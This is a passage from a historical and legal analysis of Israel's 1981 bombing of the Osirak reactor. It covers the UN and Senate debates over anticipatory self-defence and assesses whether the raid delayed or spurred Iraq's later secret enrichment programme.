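Olara Otunnu of Uganda said that Israel also failed the *Caroline* test, since Begin and the commander of the air force had both described months of planning and rehearsal. This weakened Israel's case less than it might seem, because a government can prepare for an emergency long before one arises. William Mallison, a law professor at George Washington University who thought the raid unlawful, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that Webster's wording was "particularly unfortunate". A state has to deliberate to choose a proportionate response.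 Israel's main difficulty was that no Iraqi attack was near.

The British ambassador, Sir Anthony Parsons, said that Iraq had not attacked Israel and that there was no "instant or overwhelming necessity". Niger's delegate said that Israel had not faced an "irrefutably proved and demonstrated" imminent attack. Neither delegate would have needed to discuss imminence if only an actual attack could justify force, so both seemed to accept that a clearly imminent attack could justify it too.

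Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, gave the narrowest reason. She told the Security Council after the vote that Washington thought Israel had violated the UN Charter because it "failed to exhaust peaceful means". A government could agree with her and still believe that the bombing might have been lawful if Israel had first tried for longer to change French policy.

### Israel's case for a wider right

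Blum told the Council on 12 June that Israel had acted within both Article 51 and general international law. A week later he attacked the *Caroline* test, calling it absurd to apply a rule from the 1830s to nuclear weapons. He argued that no law could oblige a state to wait for a blow it might not survive. A nuclear strike could be such a blow, especially for a small country. It might also come with so little warning that a state required to wait until the attack was imminent could wait too long. He quoted the American lawyer Myres McDougal, who wrote in 1963 that states facing modern weapons could not be expected to behave like "sitting ducks".

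This argument covers Osirak only with a further premise, which the Israeli government had supplied on 8 June when it said it had to act before the reactor started. On this view, the loss of the last acceptable chance to prevent an attack must be imminent, but the attack itself may still be years away.

The argument is persuasive when an enemy is preparing to launch a missile. McDougal was writing about weapons that could destroy a state quickly, but in June 1981 Iraq had neither a bomb nor a working reactor. If Israel had waited, it would have lost one way of stopping the programme, but France could still have withheld fuel and other governments could have put pressure on Iraq. Waiting would have led to disaster only if all those efforts failed and Iraq then used the bomb.

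In the UN Security Council's *2283rd Meeting* (1981), Dorr said that Israel had asserted, despite evidence to the contrary, that Iraq would secretly develop a bomb within three to five years. He said Israel had then assumed that Iraq would use the bomb, and concluded that Israel could attack at once. Dorr doubted that Iraq would use it, because a nuclear attack on Israel would also kill Arabs in the West Bank, Jordan and Lebanon, and Iraq would have to fear the consequences for itself. Even if Israel was right on both counts, he thought its definition of self-defence was "impossibly wide", because it would let any state use force against future dangers that it had assessed for itself.

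Dorr also asked whether Iraq could then bomb Israel, which many people believed already had nuclear weapons. In Senate testimony, John Norton Moore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, rejected such comparisons as the "fallacy of the even-handed cop-out". He pointed out that one rule can permit one attack and forbid another, because threats and alternatives differ. This is a fair reply to the claim that all preventive strikes are equally lawful or unlawful. It does not resolve Dorr's worry about who applies the rule, since each government would judge its own fears and rarely find them exaggerated.

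Several other delegates shared that worry. The Philippine delegate warned of a world in which any state could attack on "mere suspicion of bellicose intent". France's Jacques Leprette asked where the world would end up if a state could proclaim itself the judge of another's intentions even when that other state was following the rules. Japan's ambassador thought Israel should have taken its suspicions to the IAEA. Blum answered, in effect, that neither the IAEA nor the UN would have protected Israel, and he complained that the IAEA's governing board had condemned the raid without letting Israel present its case.

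### Whether threats can justify force

Article 2(4) forbids threatening force as well as using it, so Iraq's calls for Israel's liquidation were arguably illegal in their own right. Blum made this argument and complained that, as far as he could tell, the United Nations had not called Iraq to account in thirty years. Moore agreed that Iraq's claim to be permanently at war with Israel violated the Charter. The Council told Israel to make no more threats but did not ask the same of Iraq.

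An illegal threat alone does not give a state the right to use force, because Article 51 refers to an armed attack, not a threat of one. A threatened state can protest, negotiate or go to the Security Council, but the Council was unlikely to help Israel. Moore noted that the Soviet Union had regularly used its veto since about 1953 to support what he called extreme Arab views.

The state of war between Israel and Iraq was not enough to justify the raid either. Muñoz Ledo said that all war was illegal under the Charter. Mallison pointed out that if a technical state of war justified Israel's raid, it would equally justify an Iraqi attack on the Israeli reactor at Dimona. Moore, who was more sympathetic to Israel, also thought that a state of war could not justify the raid by itself. But he thought Israel could take it into account when judging how dangerous an Iraqi bomb would be, and that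 it might weaken Iraq's moral right to complain.

Under Moore's approach, a state's declared intent may help show that it will use a weapon once it has one, but the state that strikes first must still show that the danger is imminent and that it has no peaceful alternative. Even if the quotation from *al-Thawra* had been genuine, it would not have met the *Caroline* test, because it did not indicate when Iraq would attack.

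### The Waldock quotation

The most impressive legal authority Blum cited was Sir Humphrey Waldock, president of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. On 12 and 19 June, Blum quoted him as writing that it would be "a travesty of the purposes of the Charter" to make a state wait for "the first and perhaps fatal blow".

After the vote on 19 June, an Iraqi delegate, al-Qaysi, read out a longer version of the Waldock passage that Blum had quoted. In it, Waldock first wrote that states had an "imperative duty" to turn to the United Nations when a grave menace developed. He thought it would be a travesty to make them wait to be attacked, but only if the UN's action was obstructed, delayed or inadequate and the attack became "manifestly imminent". Blum had also left out a sentence in which Waldock wrote that an attack "imminent within the strict doctrine of the *Caroline*"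 would seem to come under Article 51. Earlier that day, Blum had dismissed the *Caroline* test as absurd in the nuclear age and then quoted Waldock, who relied on it, in support.

Blum (1981), in *Letter dated 29 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, told the Council that the quotation "as supplied to me, was not complete", and expressed regret. It was the second faulty quotation to embarrass Israel that month, after the one it had attributed to Iraq's rulers. But Blum had also found that al-Qaysi, who claimed to be reading Waldock's exact words, had skipped a sentence in the same paragraph. In that sentence, Waldock reported a suggestion from the UN's Atomic Energy Commission that, if states agreed to control atomic weapons by treaty, preparations for atomic warfare in breach of the treaty would have to count as an "armed attack" under Article 51.

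This sentence supports Israel's case more than the one Blum first quoted, because it covers preparations as well as an attack about to begin. But Waldock was reporting a suggestion about a treaty that did not yet exist, and it applied only to preparations that broke that treaty. The nearest equivalent in 1981 was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA had found no Iraqi violation. Proof of a secret weapons programme at Osirak would have made the argument much stronger, but in the Council Israel cited only suspicious purchases, expert opinion and unnamed intelligence sources.

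### Two law professors before the Senate

Mallison and Moore testified to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations on 25 June. Both accepted anticipatory self-defence, so they disagreed less about the law than the Council's members did. Mallison thought a state must first use any available peaceful procedures, face an actual necessity and respond in proportion. He wanted necessity and proportionality judged more strictly when the other side had not yet attacked.

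Mallison's example of a lawful strike was Britain's attack on the French fleet at Oran in 1940. France had made an armistice with Germany, and Britain feared that the Germans would take over French warships and use them for an invasion. It told the French commanders to join the war on Britain's side or disarm their ships, and threatened to sink the ships if they refused both. Commanders at Alexandria and Martinique agreed to disarm, but those at Oran refused, and the British attacked. The example supports Israel more than Mallison acknowledged, because the ships were not yet in German hands. But Britain was already at war with Germany and had offered the French two ways to avoid the attack.

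His other example was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy considered bombing the Soviet missile sites but chose a limited naval blockade, which gave diplomacy time to work, and the Organization of American States backed him. Mallison said Israel had used force as its first resort, while Kennedy had kept it as his last. This was unfair, given Israel's years of diplomacy. Mallison also thought the best peaceful means would have been to seek a just settlement for all the peoples of the Middle East, but that was a lot to ask of a government worried about one reactor.

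He considered it "decisive" that, as far as anyone knew, no state had accepted Israel's claim. Other governments' reactions mattered in international law because no court was going to hear the case, but they may also have reflected those governments' interests. Moore observed that Arab control of oil had increased Israel's diplomatic isolation, and that the United States could not easily defend Israel's position while trying to mediate in the region.

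Moore said the public record was too incomplete for him to call the raid lawful or unlawful. He would need to know whether Iraq had intended to make nuclear weapons and use them against Israel, and how soon Israel would face an attack or lose the option of striking the reactor. By including the loss of that option, he took seriously the idea that losing the chance to act might count as imminence. He also asked what would happen if Iraq left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as it could on three months' notice.

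He also asked whether Israel could build a nuclear force able to retaliate after a first strike, since it might then deter Iraq instead of bombing it. Israel's existing nuclear weapons make its need to strike seem weaker, but they might have deterred a nuclear attack without deterring the conventional war that Saddam had in mind.

Moore noted in Israel's favour that it had taken no territory, limited the attack, tried to spare lives and struck before the reactor held dangerous radioactive material. He added that Iraq had shown how little it respected the Charter by invading Iran. But he feared that other states might copy the raid, and that it might loosen restraints on attacking reactors and increase the pressure on Iraq and others to pursue nuclear weapons. He thought the Council had been one-sided in ignoring the doubts about Iraq's programme, but conceded that its finding deserved "substantial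 weight".

Later lawyers took stronger positions on both sides. The American scholar Anthony D'Amato argued in 1983 that Israel had not violated Article 2(4), because it had taken no Iraqi territory and left Iraq's political independence intact. Taken alone, that reading would permit almost any short air raid. In 2004 a panel advising the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, kept the distinction between imminent and more distant threats that Blum had wanted to abandon. It accepted that a state could act against an imminent attack. But if a hostile state was acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons and no attack was imminent, the panel concluded that a threatened state should take its evidence to the Security Council and not act alone.

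### Why Washington condemned but did not punish

The Reagan administration condemned the raid within days and suspended the delivery of four more F-16s to Israel, though other military equipment continued to arrive. It also told Congress that Israel "may" have substantially violated a 1952 agreement that limited its use of American weapons to purposes such as legitimate self-defence.

Stoessel, the acting secretary of state, told senators on 18 June that the administration had reached no legal conclusion under the arms export law and considered the issue "political rather than legal". The next day Kirkpatrick told the Security Council that Israel had violated the Charter. The two statements are in tension because, as Moore explained, the arms agreement's reference to self-defence seems generally to follow the Charter. But he also explained that American law no longer cut off arms supplies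 automatically. Even after a clear violation, the president or Congress had to decide separately to stop them, and neither had done so.

At the UN, Kirkpatrick said the United States would not approve a decision on Iraq's complaint that harmed Israel's basic interests or was "unfairly punitive". She called Israel an important ally and quoted Reagan as saying that it "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move". She also praised Hammadi's restraint in the negotiations, but he told the Council that the text would have been much better without American support for Israel. As a permanent member, the United States could veto any resolution, so Iraq had to give up its demand for sanctions to get a unanimous condemnation.

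The Soviet delegate accused Washington of complicity, citing a report in *The Washington Post* that Israel had asked for and received American help in assessing the damage that 2,000-pound bombs would do to a nuclear plant. It is unclear from the report what American officials made of the request, and the report does not show that they knew of a plan to attack Osirak. Kirkpatrick had already denied that the United States had encouraged the raid or known about it beforehand.

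### A condemnation without a lasting penalty

The Reagan administration resumed F-16 deliveries in August. On 13 November the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 36/27, which was harsher than the Council's decision. It condemned the raid as an act of aggression, warned Israel not to repeat it and demanded compensation. But the Assembly could not force Israel to comply. Israel did not pay Iraq, open Dimona to inspectors or withdraw the Begin doctrine.

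The episode gives little legal support to a right of preventive attack. States can change customary law by acting in a new way if others accept the act as lawful, but in 1981 other states refused to accept the strike as lawful. Dorr had urged the Council to rule on it because Israel claimed that it could do the same again. Even the *Jerusalem Post*, which defended Israel's moral right to bomb the reactor, admitted that other countries would not readily recognise the raid as a legitimate pre-emptive strike.

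The political precedent was more encouraging to a government considering such an attack. Israel had destroyed the reactor, and the consequences were a condemnation and a short delay in receiving some aircraft. Because the United States could veto sanctions, Israel was treated more leniently than a state without a powerful ally could expect. Hammadi warned the Council that failing to impose sanctions would encourage Israel to repeat its aggression. Blum replied that Israel would treat the resolution "with the respect it deserves".

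## What Iraq's weapons programme did after the strike

In September 1981, three months after the raid, Saddam brought the physicist Jafar Jafar back to Iraq's nuclear programme. He had earlier jailed Jafar on suspicion of working with the opposition. According to the scientists' memoirs that Reiter cites, Saddam asked why Israel could have nuclear weapons when Iraq could not, and said Iraq needed "something to deter them with". He told Jafar to build a bomb in secret, saying, "From today, that's our goal."

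When an American-led coalition attacked Iraq in January 1991, the programme had cost billions of dollars without producing a bomb. Defenders of the raid credit it with delaying an Iraqi bomb, while critics blame it for the weapons programme. They are often arguing about different things, because a strike can lead a country to start a weapons programme, expand it or hide it without bringing a bomb any nearer.

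### An ambition without an organisation

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reconstructed the programme's history from new Iraqi sources. She interviewed Jafar and other scientists after the 2003 invasion. For a later book, she also worked in archives and spoke to decision makers, according to the Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*.

She found the Iraqi effort was in a state of "drift" on the eve of the raid. Iraq lacked the larger, uninspected facilities, more consistent political direction and basic organisational resources it needed to get a bomb. Without them, its pursuit of a weapon was "both directionless and disorganized", in a passage Bennett Ramberg quotes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Saddam had made matters worse by jailing two of his senior scientists, Jafar and Husayn al-Shahristani, and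 by starting a war with Iran that drained Iraq's resources.

All of this is consistent with the recordings of 1978 and 1979, in which Saddam explained why he wanted a bomb. A ruler can want a weapon for years without giving anyone the authority, staff and buildings to make it. In *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, Fields describes Iraq's desire for a bomb before the raid as "more aspirational than operational".

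Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the attack had "mixed effects". It triggered a new, covert weapons programme but forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq "stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability". She infers from this that a preventive attack can increase the long-term risk that the target state will acquire nuclear weapons. Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, quote her as saying that the most important result was "a transformation and intensification of Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons". By their summary, she thinks that both the raid's admirers and those who say it only made things worse have missed something, and that Iraq was too unusual to predict the effects of an attack elsewhere.

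### From a French reactor to Iraqi factories

Iraq first hoped to replace Osirak, and Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay, but France never rebuilt it. Jafar's scientists turned to enriching uranium. Jafar later told UN inspectors that enrichment appealed to the government because it would also give Iraq trained staff and factories with civilian uses. Enrichment also meant that Iraq could work without a foreign reactor, foreign fuel or French technicians on site. The Federation of American Scientists writes that Iraq tried to make the programme self-sufficient.

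The scientists tried several enrichment methods at once, as the United States had done during the Second World War. Their main choice was electromagnetic isotope separation. Operators turn a uranium compound into a beam of charged particles and pass it through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter isotope, U-235, slightly more than that of U-238, so the two land in separate collectors. Each machine separates very little, and technicians must stop it regularly to recover the uranium, so a factory needs dozens of them. American scientists had used this method to make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and much of their data was no longer secret.

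Jay Davis and David Kay, who both served on the teams that inspected Iraq after the Gulf War, write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that Iraq began exploring the electromagnetic method of enriching uranium at Tuwaitha in 1982. The method suited a country with cheap electricity, and any research laboratory could buy the parts. Intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts had all overlooked it. Even after the first inspections, some experts found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied so heavily on such an unpromising technique.

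Iraq also worked on gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas passes through porous barriers and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. That project lasted from 1982 to mid-1987 and filled three large buildings at Tuwaitha, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. The electromagnetic work went on nearby, which worried many of its staff because Israel had bombed the reactor on the same site.

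The scientists then turned to centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* describes a first model, tested from mid-1987 to late 1989, that vibrated badly and used a lot of power. A later, better model was based on designs from a former employee of the German firm MAN Technologie.

Enriching uranium was harder for Iraq than using Osirak would have been if nobody had interfered. France had been supplying a finished reactor and its fuel, and Italy the laboratories. For enrichment, Iraq had to develop machines that few countries had ever built, then set up factories to make them by the dozen.

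### Why it took so long

Braut-Hegghammer (2016) writes in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that the programme "made little progress" in its early years, although the raid had made Saddam more determined. In 1985 the leading scientists promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody dared to tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency, which was under Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, and Saddam put Kamil in charge of the scientists.

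Kamil ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere, and the programme began to improve. Braut-Hegghammer traces the earlier trouble to how Saddam governed. He had created competing agencies that blamed one another, and because he knew nothing about nuclear science, he depended on what his scientists chose to report. The scientists, some of whom joked that they were practising "unclear physics", spent days in meetings arguing over who was responsible for delays.

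Some of the years of delay attributed to the raid would have happened anyway, because Iraq's weapons programme was badly managed. Enrichment was a slower route than plutonium, but the same managers would have run a secret plutonium project at Osirak, where they would also have had to deceive the French.

The war with Iran, which lasted until 1988, had similar effects. It took money and skilled people that the nuclear programme could have used, whichever route Iraq followed. It also gave Saddam a reason unrelated to Israel for wanting a bomb, and the Iranian raid of September 1980 had already shown him that an enemy could reach Tuwaitha. Historians therefore cannot attribute everything that changed after June 1981 to the Israeli attack.

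### How far Iraq had got by 1991

The programme's most important factory was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. A Yugoslav firm put up the buildings to Iraqi specifications, and Iraq then built a copy of the whole complex at Ash Sharqat, in the north. Davis and Kay report that Tarmiya's main hall had room for 70 electromagnetic separators. Installation began in January 1990 at about one a month. When the war started a year later, eight were running and 17 more were in assembly. At one a month, Iraq would have filled the hall in late 1995.

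If all 70 separators had worked as designed, Tarmiya could have produced 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Iraq declared that the plant had actually produced about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 4 per cent. That contains about 24 grams of U-235, roughly a thousandth of the IAEA's significant quantity. Davis and Kay thought highly of Iraq's engineers but could not say whether they would have got all 70 separators to work.

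After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to seize the French fuel. This crash programme also required about 50 centrifuges to raise other uranium from 80 to 93 per cent enrichment. Some UN inspectors speculated that it could have produced a bomb by mid-1991. Reiter doubts this, because Iraq had still not built the centrifuges, made the gas to feed them or solved several problems in the weapon's design. In autumn 1990, Kamil told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of having nuclear weapons. Braut-Hegghammer writes that this was untrue, so her own use of "threshold" in the 2011 article should not be read as meaning that a bomb was weeks or months away.

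Estimates of when Iraq would have built a nuclear weapon assume that it did not invade Kuwait and provoke a war. The most alarming is from the political scientist Richard Betts, who writes in *The Osirak fallacy* that Saddam might have had a nuclear weapon if he had waited another year to invade. The table also includes figures from Jafar and David Albright, both of whom Reiter cites.

| Who made the estimate | When Iraq might have succeeded | What the estimate refers to |
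|---|---|---|
| Betts | Possibly 1991 | A usable weapon |
| Davis and Kay | 18 to 30 months away | Enough material for one bomb |
| Jafar, in 1990 | 1993 or 1994 | Enough material for one bomb, from centrifuges |
| Albright | 1995 | Enough material for two bombs, from both main methods |
| Braut-Hegghammer | Mid-1990s | Nuclear weapons |
| Fields | Mid-to-late 1990s | A nuclear weapon capability |

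Betts's date is hard to reconcile with 24 grams of U-235 at Tarmiya, unless the crash programme had gone almost perfectly. The other dates agree fairly well, especially as several refer only to the uranium. According to Reiter, once Iraq had enough uranium it still had to shape the explosives that would compress it, make a device to start the chain reaction, turn the uranium into bomb parts, and fit the bomb on a plane or missile.

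### Whether the raid started the programme

Iraqi scientists, including Khadduri, usually say that the strike prompted Iraq's secret weapons programme. The Harvard physicist Richard Wilson, who visited the ruined reactor, told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn much the same. In *Osirak Revisited* (2005), the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis writes that the scientists all said Osirak had not been part of a secret weapons programme and that the secret enrichment effort began in the days just after the raid. He concludes that the attack probably turned a "virtual" bomb programme into a real one.

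They were not unanimous about Osirak. Khidhir Hamza says Saddam ordered his nuclear scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Reiter accepts this, and also writes that before the raid Iraq had plans to make a bomb with plutonium from Osirak. However, his account of why Saddam bought the reactor relies partly on the untraced 1975 remark about an Arab atomic weapon, which he takes from a later book.

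The Geneva physicist André Gsponer (2001) says he concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to use electromagnetic separation to enrich uranium. If he was right, the raid cannot have given Iraqi scientists the idea. But he wrote his report in 1995, after inspectors had revealed the machines. Interest in a technique is also much less than a programme to use it, and Davis and Kay date the actual work to 1982.

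Charles Duelfer, who led the later part of the American search for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, published his findings in 2004. The Duelfer Report, as quoted by Jeffrey Lewis, concludes that the reactor's destruction and Iraq's failure to replace it "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" by the mid-1980s. This finding gives critics of the raid less support than they often claim. It attributes the change partly to Iraq's failure to replace the reactor, for which French policy was partly responsible. The phrase "more clandestine" also leaves room for some secret work before the raid, and the sentence does not address whether Iraq got closer to a bomb as a result.

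The witnesses also had reasons to blame Israel. Jafar repeatedly told the UN inspectors that Iraq had obeyed all the rules at Osirak, and complained that nobody had compensated it for the bombing. Davis and Kay thought such conversations had a "we hadn't cheated yet" flavour. The Security Council had recognised Iraq's claim to redress, which would have looked much weaker if a leading Iraqi scientist had admitted that the reactor was for weapons.

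According to Musings on Iraq's *Review Unrevealed Milestones in the Iraqi National Nuclear Program 1981-1991* (2024), Khadduri and two colleagues published a book in 2011 partly to answer two other Iraqi scientists, whom they accused of spreading misinformation to support American claims about Iraq's weapons. The publisher's synopsis, reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's (2011), describes a covert programme that first concentrated on enrichment and only "later turned to military objectives". That is hard to reconcile with what Saddam reportedly told Jafar in September 1981. But enrichment and weapon design were separate jobs, so the scientists could have known from the beginning that the enrichment was for a weapon and started designing one much later.

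Hamza had the opposite incentives. His defenders included Richard Perle and James Woolsey, former American officials who favoured invading Iraq. Kamil called Hamza a "professional liar". But Hamza agreed with the other scientists on one point, saying in 2000 that Israel had "made a mistake" because destroying the reactor relieved Saddam of his problems with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

People with opposite motives agree about the change after the raid, and their agreement is stronger evidence than any single account. It supports Braut-Hegghammer's finding that Saddam set up an organised, secret enrichment programme in response to the attack. It does not rule out that he would have done so anyway. He already wanted a bomb, and if France had caught Iraq cheating and stopped the fuel, he would have had a similar reason to start again in secret.

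### How much it grew

Reiter writes that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. That is about 17 times as many scientists and 25 times as much money. Critics of the raid quote these figures most often. The political scientist Colin Kahl repeated them in an argument that RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) reproduces.

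Reiter's sources are a television interview that Hamza gave in February 2003 and Jafar's memoir. The later figures also have better support, because Davis and Kay, inspectors who had been to the sites, published similar ones in 1992. They roughly estimated that the programme had 7,000 scientists and another 20,000 workers, and that the total value of equipment and personnel between 1981 and 1991 was $5 billion to $10 billion. Reiter's $10 billion is the top of that range. Other counts are lower. Bob Woodward, quoted in +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*, wrote of 5,000 people in a project that Iraq called PC3.

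The figures for spending before the raid are much less reliable. Reiter does not say what period the $400 million covers, so it may be wrong to compare it with ten years of later spending. Davis and Kay also report that the bombing cost Iraq $750 million in hard currency. If that is right, the $400 million must be an annual sum, exclude the reactor or be mistaken, because the raid could not have destroyed more than the whole programme had spent. The ratio of 25 between spending after and before the raid is therefore unreliable.

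Even an accurate count of the programme's staff would exaggerate the raid's effect on Saddam's commitment. Before 1981 Iraq was buying a reactor that French companies had designed and were largely building. Afterwards it did nearly everything itself, which takes far more people for the same result. Some of the growth also came late, after Kamil took over and the war with Iran ended. Tarmiya, which Davis and Kay estimate cost $2 billion to $3 billion to build, did not get its first separators until 1990.

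The raid very likely enlarged the programme. Saddam funded it during an expensive war, when he had good reason to save money. Khadduri recalled that the scientists had "unlimited resources" after the attack, which cannot be literally true but suggests that they were not short of money.

### What outsiders could no longer see

Before the raid, the most suspicious nuclear project in Iraq was in a building where many foreigners were present. Afterwards, Iraq used the wrecked reactor to hide its nuclear work, letting inspectors confirm that Osirak was out of action and encouraging the belief that its nuclear ambitions had ended there. Reiter, citing the former weapons inspector Scott Ritter, adds that the Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis how to scatter and disguise factories, shield sources of heat from detection, and build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the structure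 standing.

The deception kept coalition planners from identifying Tarmiya's purpose during the Gulf War. They thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying out equipment. The coalition realized from this reaction that the site was important and destroyed it in large raids. Inspectors learned what the plant was for only after the war, with the help of a defector who said he had worked on the electromagnetic project.

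Jeremy Tamsett, the scholar who made the fullest case for the raid in 2004, argued that the bombing drew attention to Iraq and made sensitive equipment harder to buy. Reiter replied that Iraq later acquired a Japanese high-speed camera, a German X-ray machine for studying explosions, and German centrifuge technology. Iraq's purchases in the late 1980s support Reiter, because even if other governments were more suspicious after 1981, they did not stop the most important sales.

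Iraq's concealment of its programme is the best documented change after the raid, because inspectors found the factories. It is less certain how much the raid caused it. Iraq did some of the secret research at Tuwaitha itself, close to the two smaller reactors that the IAEA continued to inspect, and could have exploited the limits of those inspections even with Osirak still standing. Reiter concedes that effective inspections of Osirak might eventually have driven Iraq to work in secret anyway, but he thinks the raid made this happen sooner.

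### Whether the raid delayed a bomb

Ten weeks after the attack, the State Department's intelligence bureau judged that the raid had "set back temporarily" a research programme aimed at a weapons option, but might have heightened Iraq's interest in eventually acquiring a bomb (quoted in Daragahi, 2021, *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor*). Braut-Hegghammer reached a similar conclusion thirty years later.

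Israel claimed that the strike had delayed Iraq's weapons programme by ten years or more, and in 2002 the former prime minister Ehud Barak said the delay was as much as fifteen years. President Bill Clinton later said the raid had kept Saddam "from developing nuclear power". Amos Yadlin, who had flown on the mission, wrote that Iraq's programme was "never fully resumed". The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls that statement misleading at best. It is wrong about the programme as a whole, which became far larger after the raid.

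Iraq made little progress towards a plutonium bomb after the strike. In 1985, after France had declined to rebuild Osirak, Iraq began Project 182, a plan to build a secret reactor. The design needed heavy water, which Iraq did not know how to make in quantity. According to the IAEA reports that Reiter cites, the reactor never got beyond theoretical studies, and Iraq seems to have abandoned it in 1988. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, said in 1997 that Iraq had kept its interest in plutonium but given it a lower priority, according to +972 Magazine's *The myth of the Osirak bombing and the march to Iran*. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium, and Davis and Kay found that Iraq had separated about 6 grams in all, half of it from fuel that it had secretly irradiated in its old Soviet reactor.

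Tamsett mainly argued that losing the plutonium route forced Iraq into enrichment, where it met problems it could not solve in time. On this view, Iraq might have had a nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait if the raid had not happened. Hamza said it would have had one by 1990. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, more modestly thought that the raid delayed Iraq just enough for the Gulf War to come before it had a weapon, and that the inspections and sanctions that followed ended the programme for good.

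Reiter and Betts reply that Iraq lost little, because Osirak was a poor route to a bomb. Betts adds that Iraq had "made no move" towards a plant that could extract plutonium on a significant scale. He overlooks the pilot plant that Italy had supplied, although it was probably too small to do this. He also goes too far in saying there is no evidence that the raid delayed Iraq. Iraq lost a finished reactor and switched to untested machinery, which is evidence of delay, though not conclusive, since nobody can know what Iraq would have done with the reactor.

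Reiter also argues that Iraq would not have had a bomb by the Gulf War even with enough plutonium, because by 1991 it had not worked out how to build a weapon with any material. Hamza's claim is particularly doubtful, because it requires a few hundred scientists to have solved by 1990 what several thousand had not solved by 1991. But weapon design may have lagged partly because Iraq had no material to put in a weapon. If plutonium had been accumulating in the mid-1980s, Saddam might have moved people to bomb design much earlier. Reiter's argument therefore makes an Iraqi bomb in 1990 unlikely but does not rule it out.

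### A simple model of delay

A short calculation shows why the two sides can accept the same facts and still disagree. Suppose that a state needs an amount of work *W* to build a bomb and does *r* units of work a year. Without a strike, it will take

*T*₀ = *W* / *r*

A strike stops work for *D* years and forces the state onto a new route that needs *W′* units. It also makes the state try harder, multiplying its effort by *k*. The time from the strike to a bomb is then

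*T*₁ = *D* + *W′* / (*k r*)

The following numbers are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured them for Iraq. Let *W* be 8 and *r* be 1, so that the state would have a bomb in 8 years if left alone. Let the strike cost 2 years and double the work to 16. If effort does not grow, the bomb takes 18 years, and the strike has gained ten. If effort doubles, it takes 2 + 16/2 = 10 years, a gain of two. If effort triples, it takes 2 + 16/3, or about 7.3 years, and the strike has brought the bomb closer. The break-even point is

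*k* = *W′* / (*W* − *rD*) = 16/6 ≈ 2.7

A strike can provoke a much larger programme and still delay the bomb. Critics who cite only the growth in staff have not shown that the raid backfired. If 17 times as many scientists had meant 17 times the effort, Iraq would have had a bomb under the model in about three years, by 1984. Iraq still had none in 1991, so most of the extra staff were either doing work that the reactor would have made unnecessary or doing it badly.

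The length of the delay also depends on when the extra effort begins. Suppose that after the two-year disruption the state works at its old pace for four years and only then triples its effort, as Iraq may roughly have done when Kamil took over. It completes 4 units of work at the old pace and needs another 4 years for the remaining 12. The total is 10 years, compared with 7.3 if the effort triples right after the disruption. On these numbers, the strike still delays the programme by two years.

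The biggest uncertainty is *T*₀, the time Iraq would have needed without a strike. The eight-year estimate depends on the reactor route working. If Reiter is right, Iraq might have spent four years trying to cheat at Osirak before France cut off the fuel, and then have had to start on the same 16 units of enrichment. At the old level of effort, that would have taken 20 years in total, so the strike would have brought the bomb closer even without any growth in effort, by ending a hopeless project early. The claim that the raid accelerated an Iraqi bomb therefore depends heavily on Osirak being unable to produce one. If Iraq could have fooled the French, the raid probably delayed the bomb.

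The programme's pace before the strike is also uncertain. If it was as aimless as Braut-Hegghammer found, progress was slow in 1981 and a bomb was further away than Israel feared. How much further depends on whether Saddam would have reorganised the programme without the strike, and neither the recordings nor the scientists' accounts can establish that.

Judging the strike by time to a bomb also leaves out Pollack's point that a delay can be worth more than its length, because something else may stop the programme in the meantime. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait led to a war and to inspectors with the power to destroy what they found, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981. Without the war and inspections, Iraq would have had a bomb in the 1990s from factories that Israel had not found, according to most of the estimates. Jeffrey Lewis thought the fair comparison was between the risk from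 a plutonium reactor under safeguards and the risk from a secret enrichment programme, and wrote that he would "rather have the former".

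## What other attacks on nuclear programmes show

We can't observe what would have happened in Iraq without the raid, but other governments have also bombed nuclear facilities, and still more have considered it. After Israel destroyed a second reactor, in Syria in 2007, the American political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps set out to list every such case since 1941. Their *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) summarises the two resulting studies, one of when states attack and the other of whether attacks delay a bomb.

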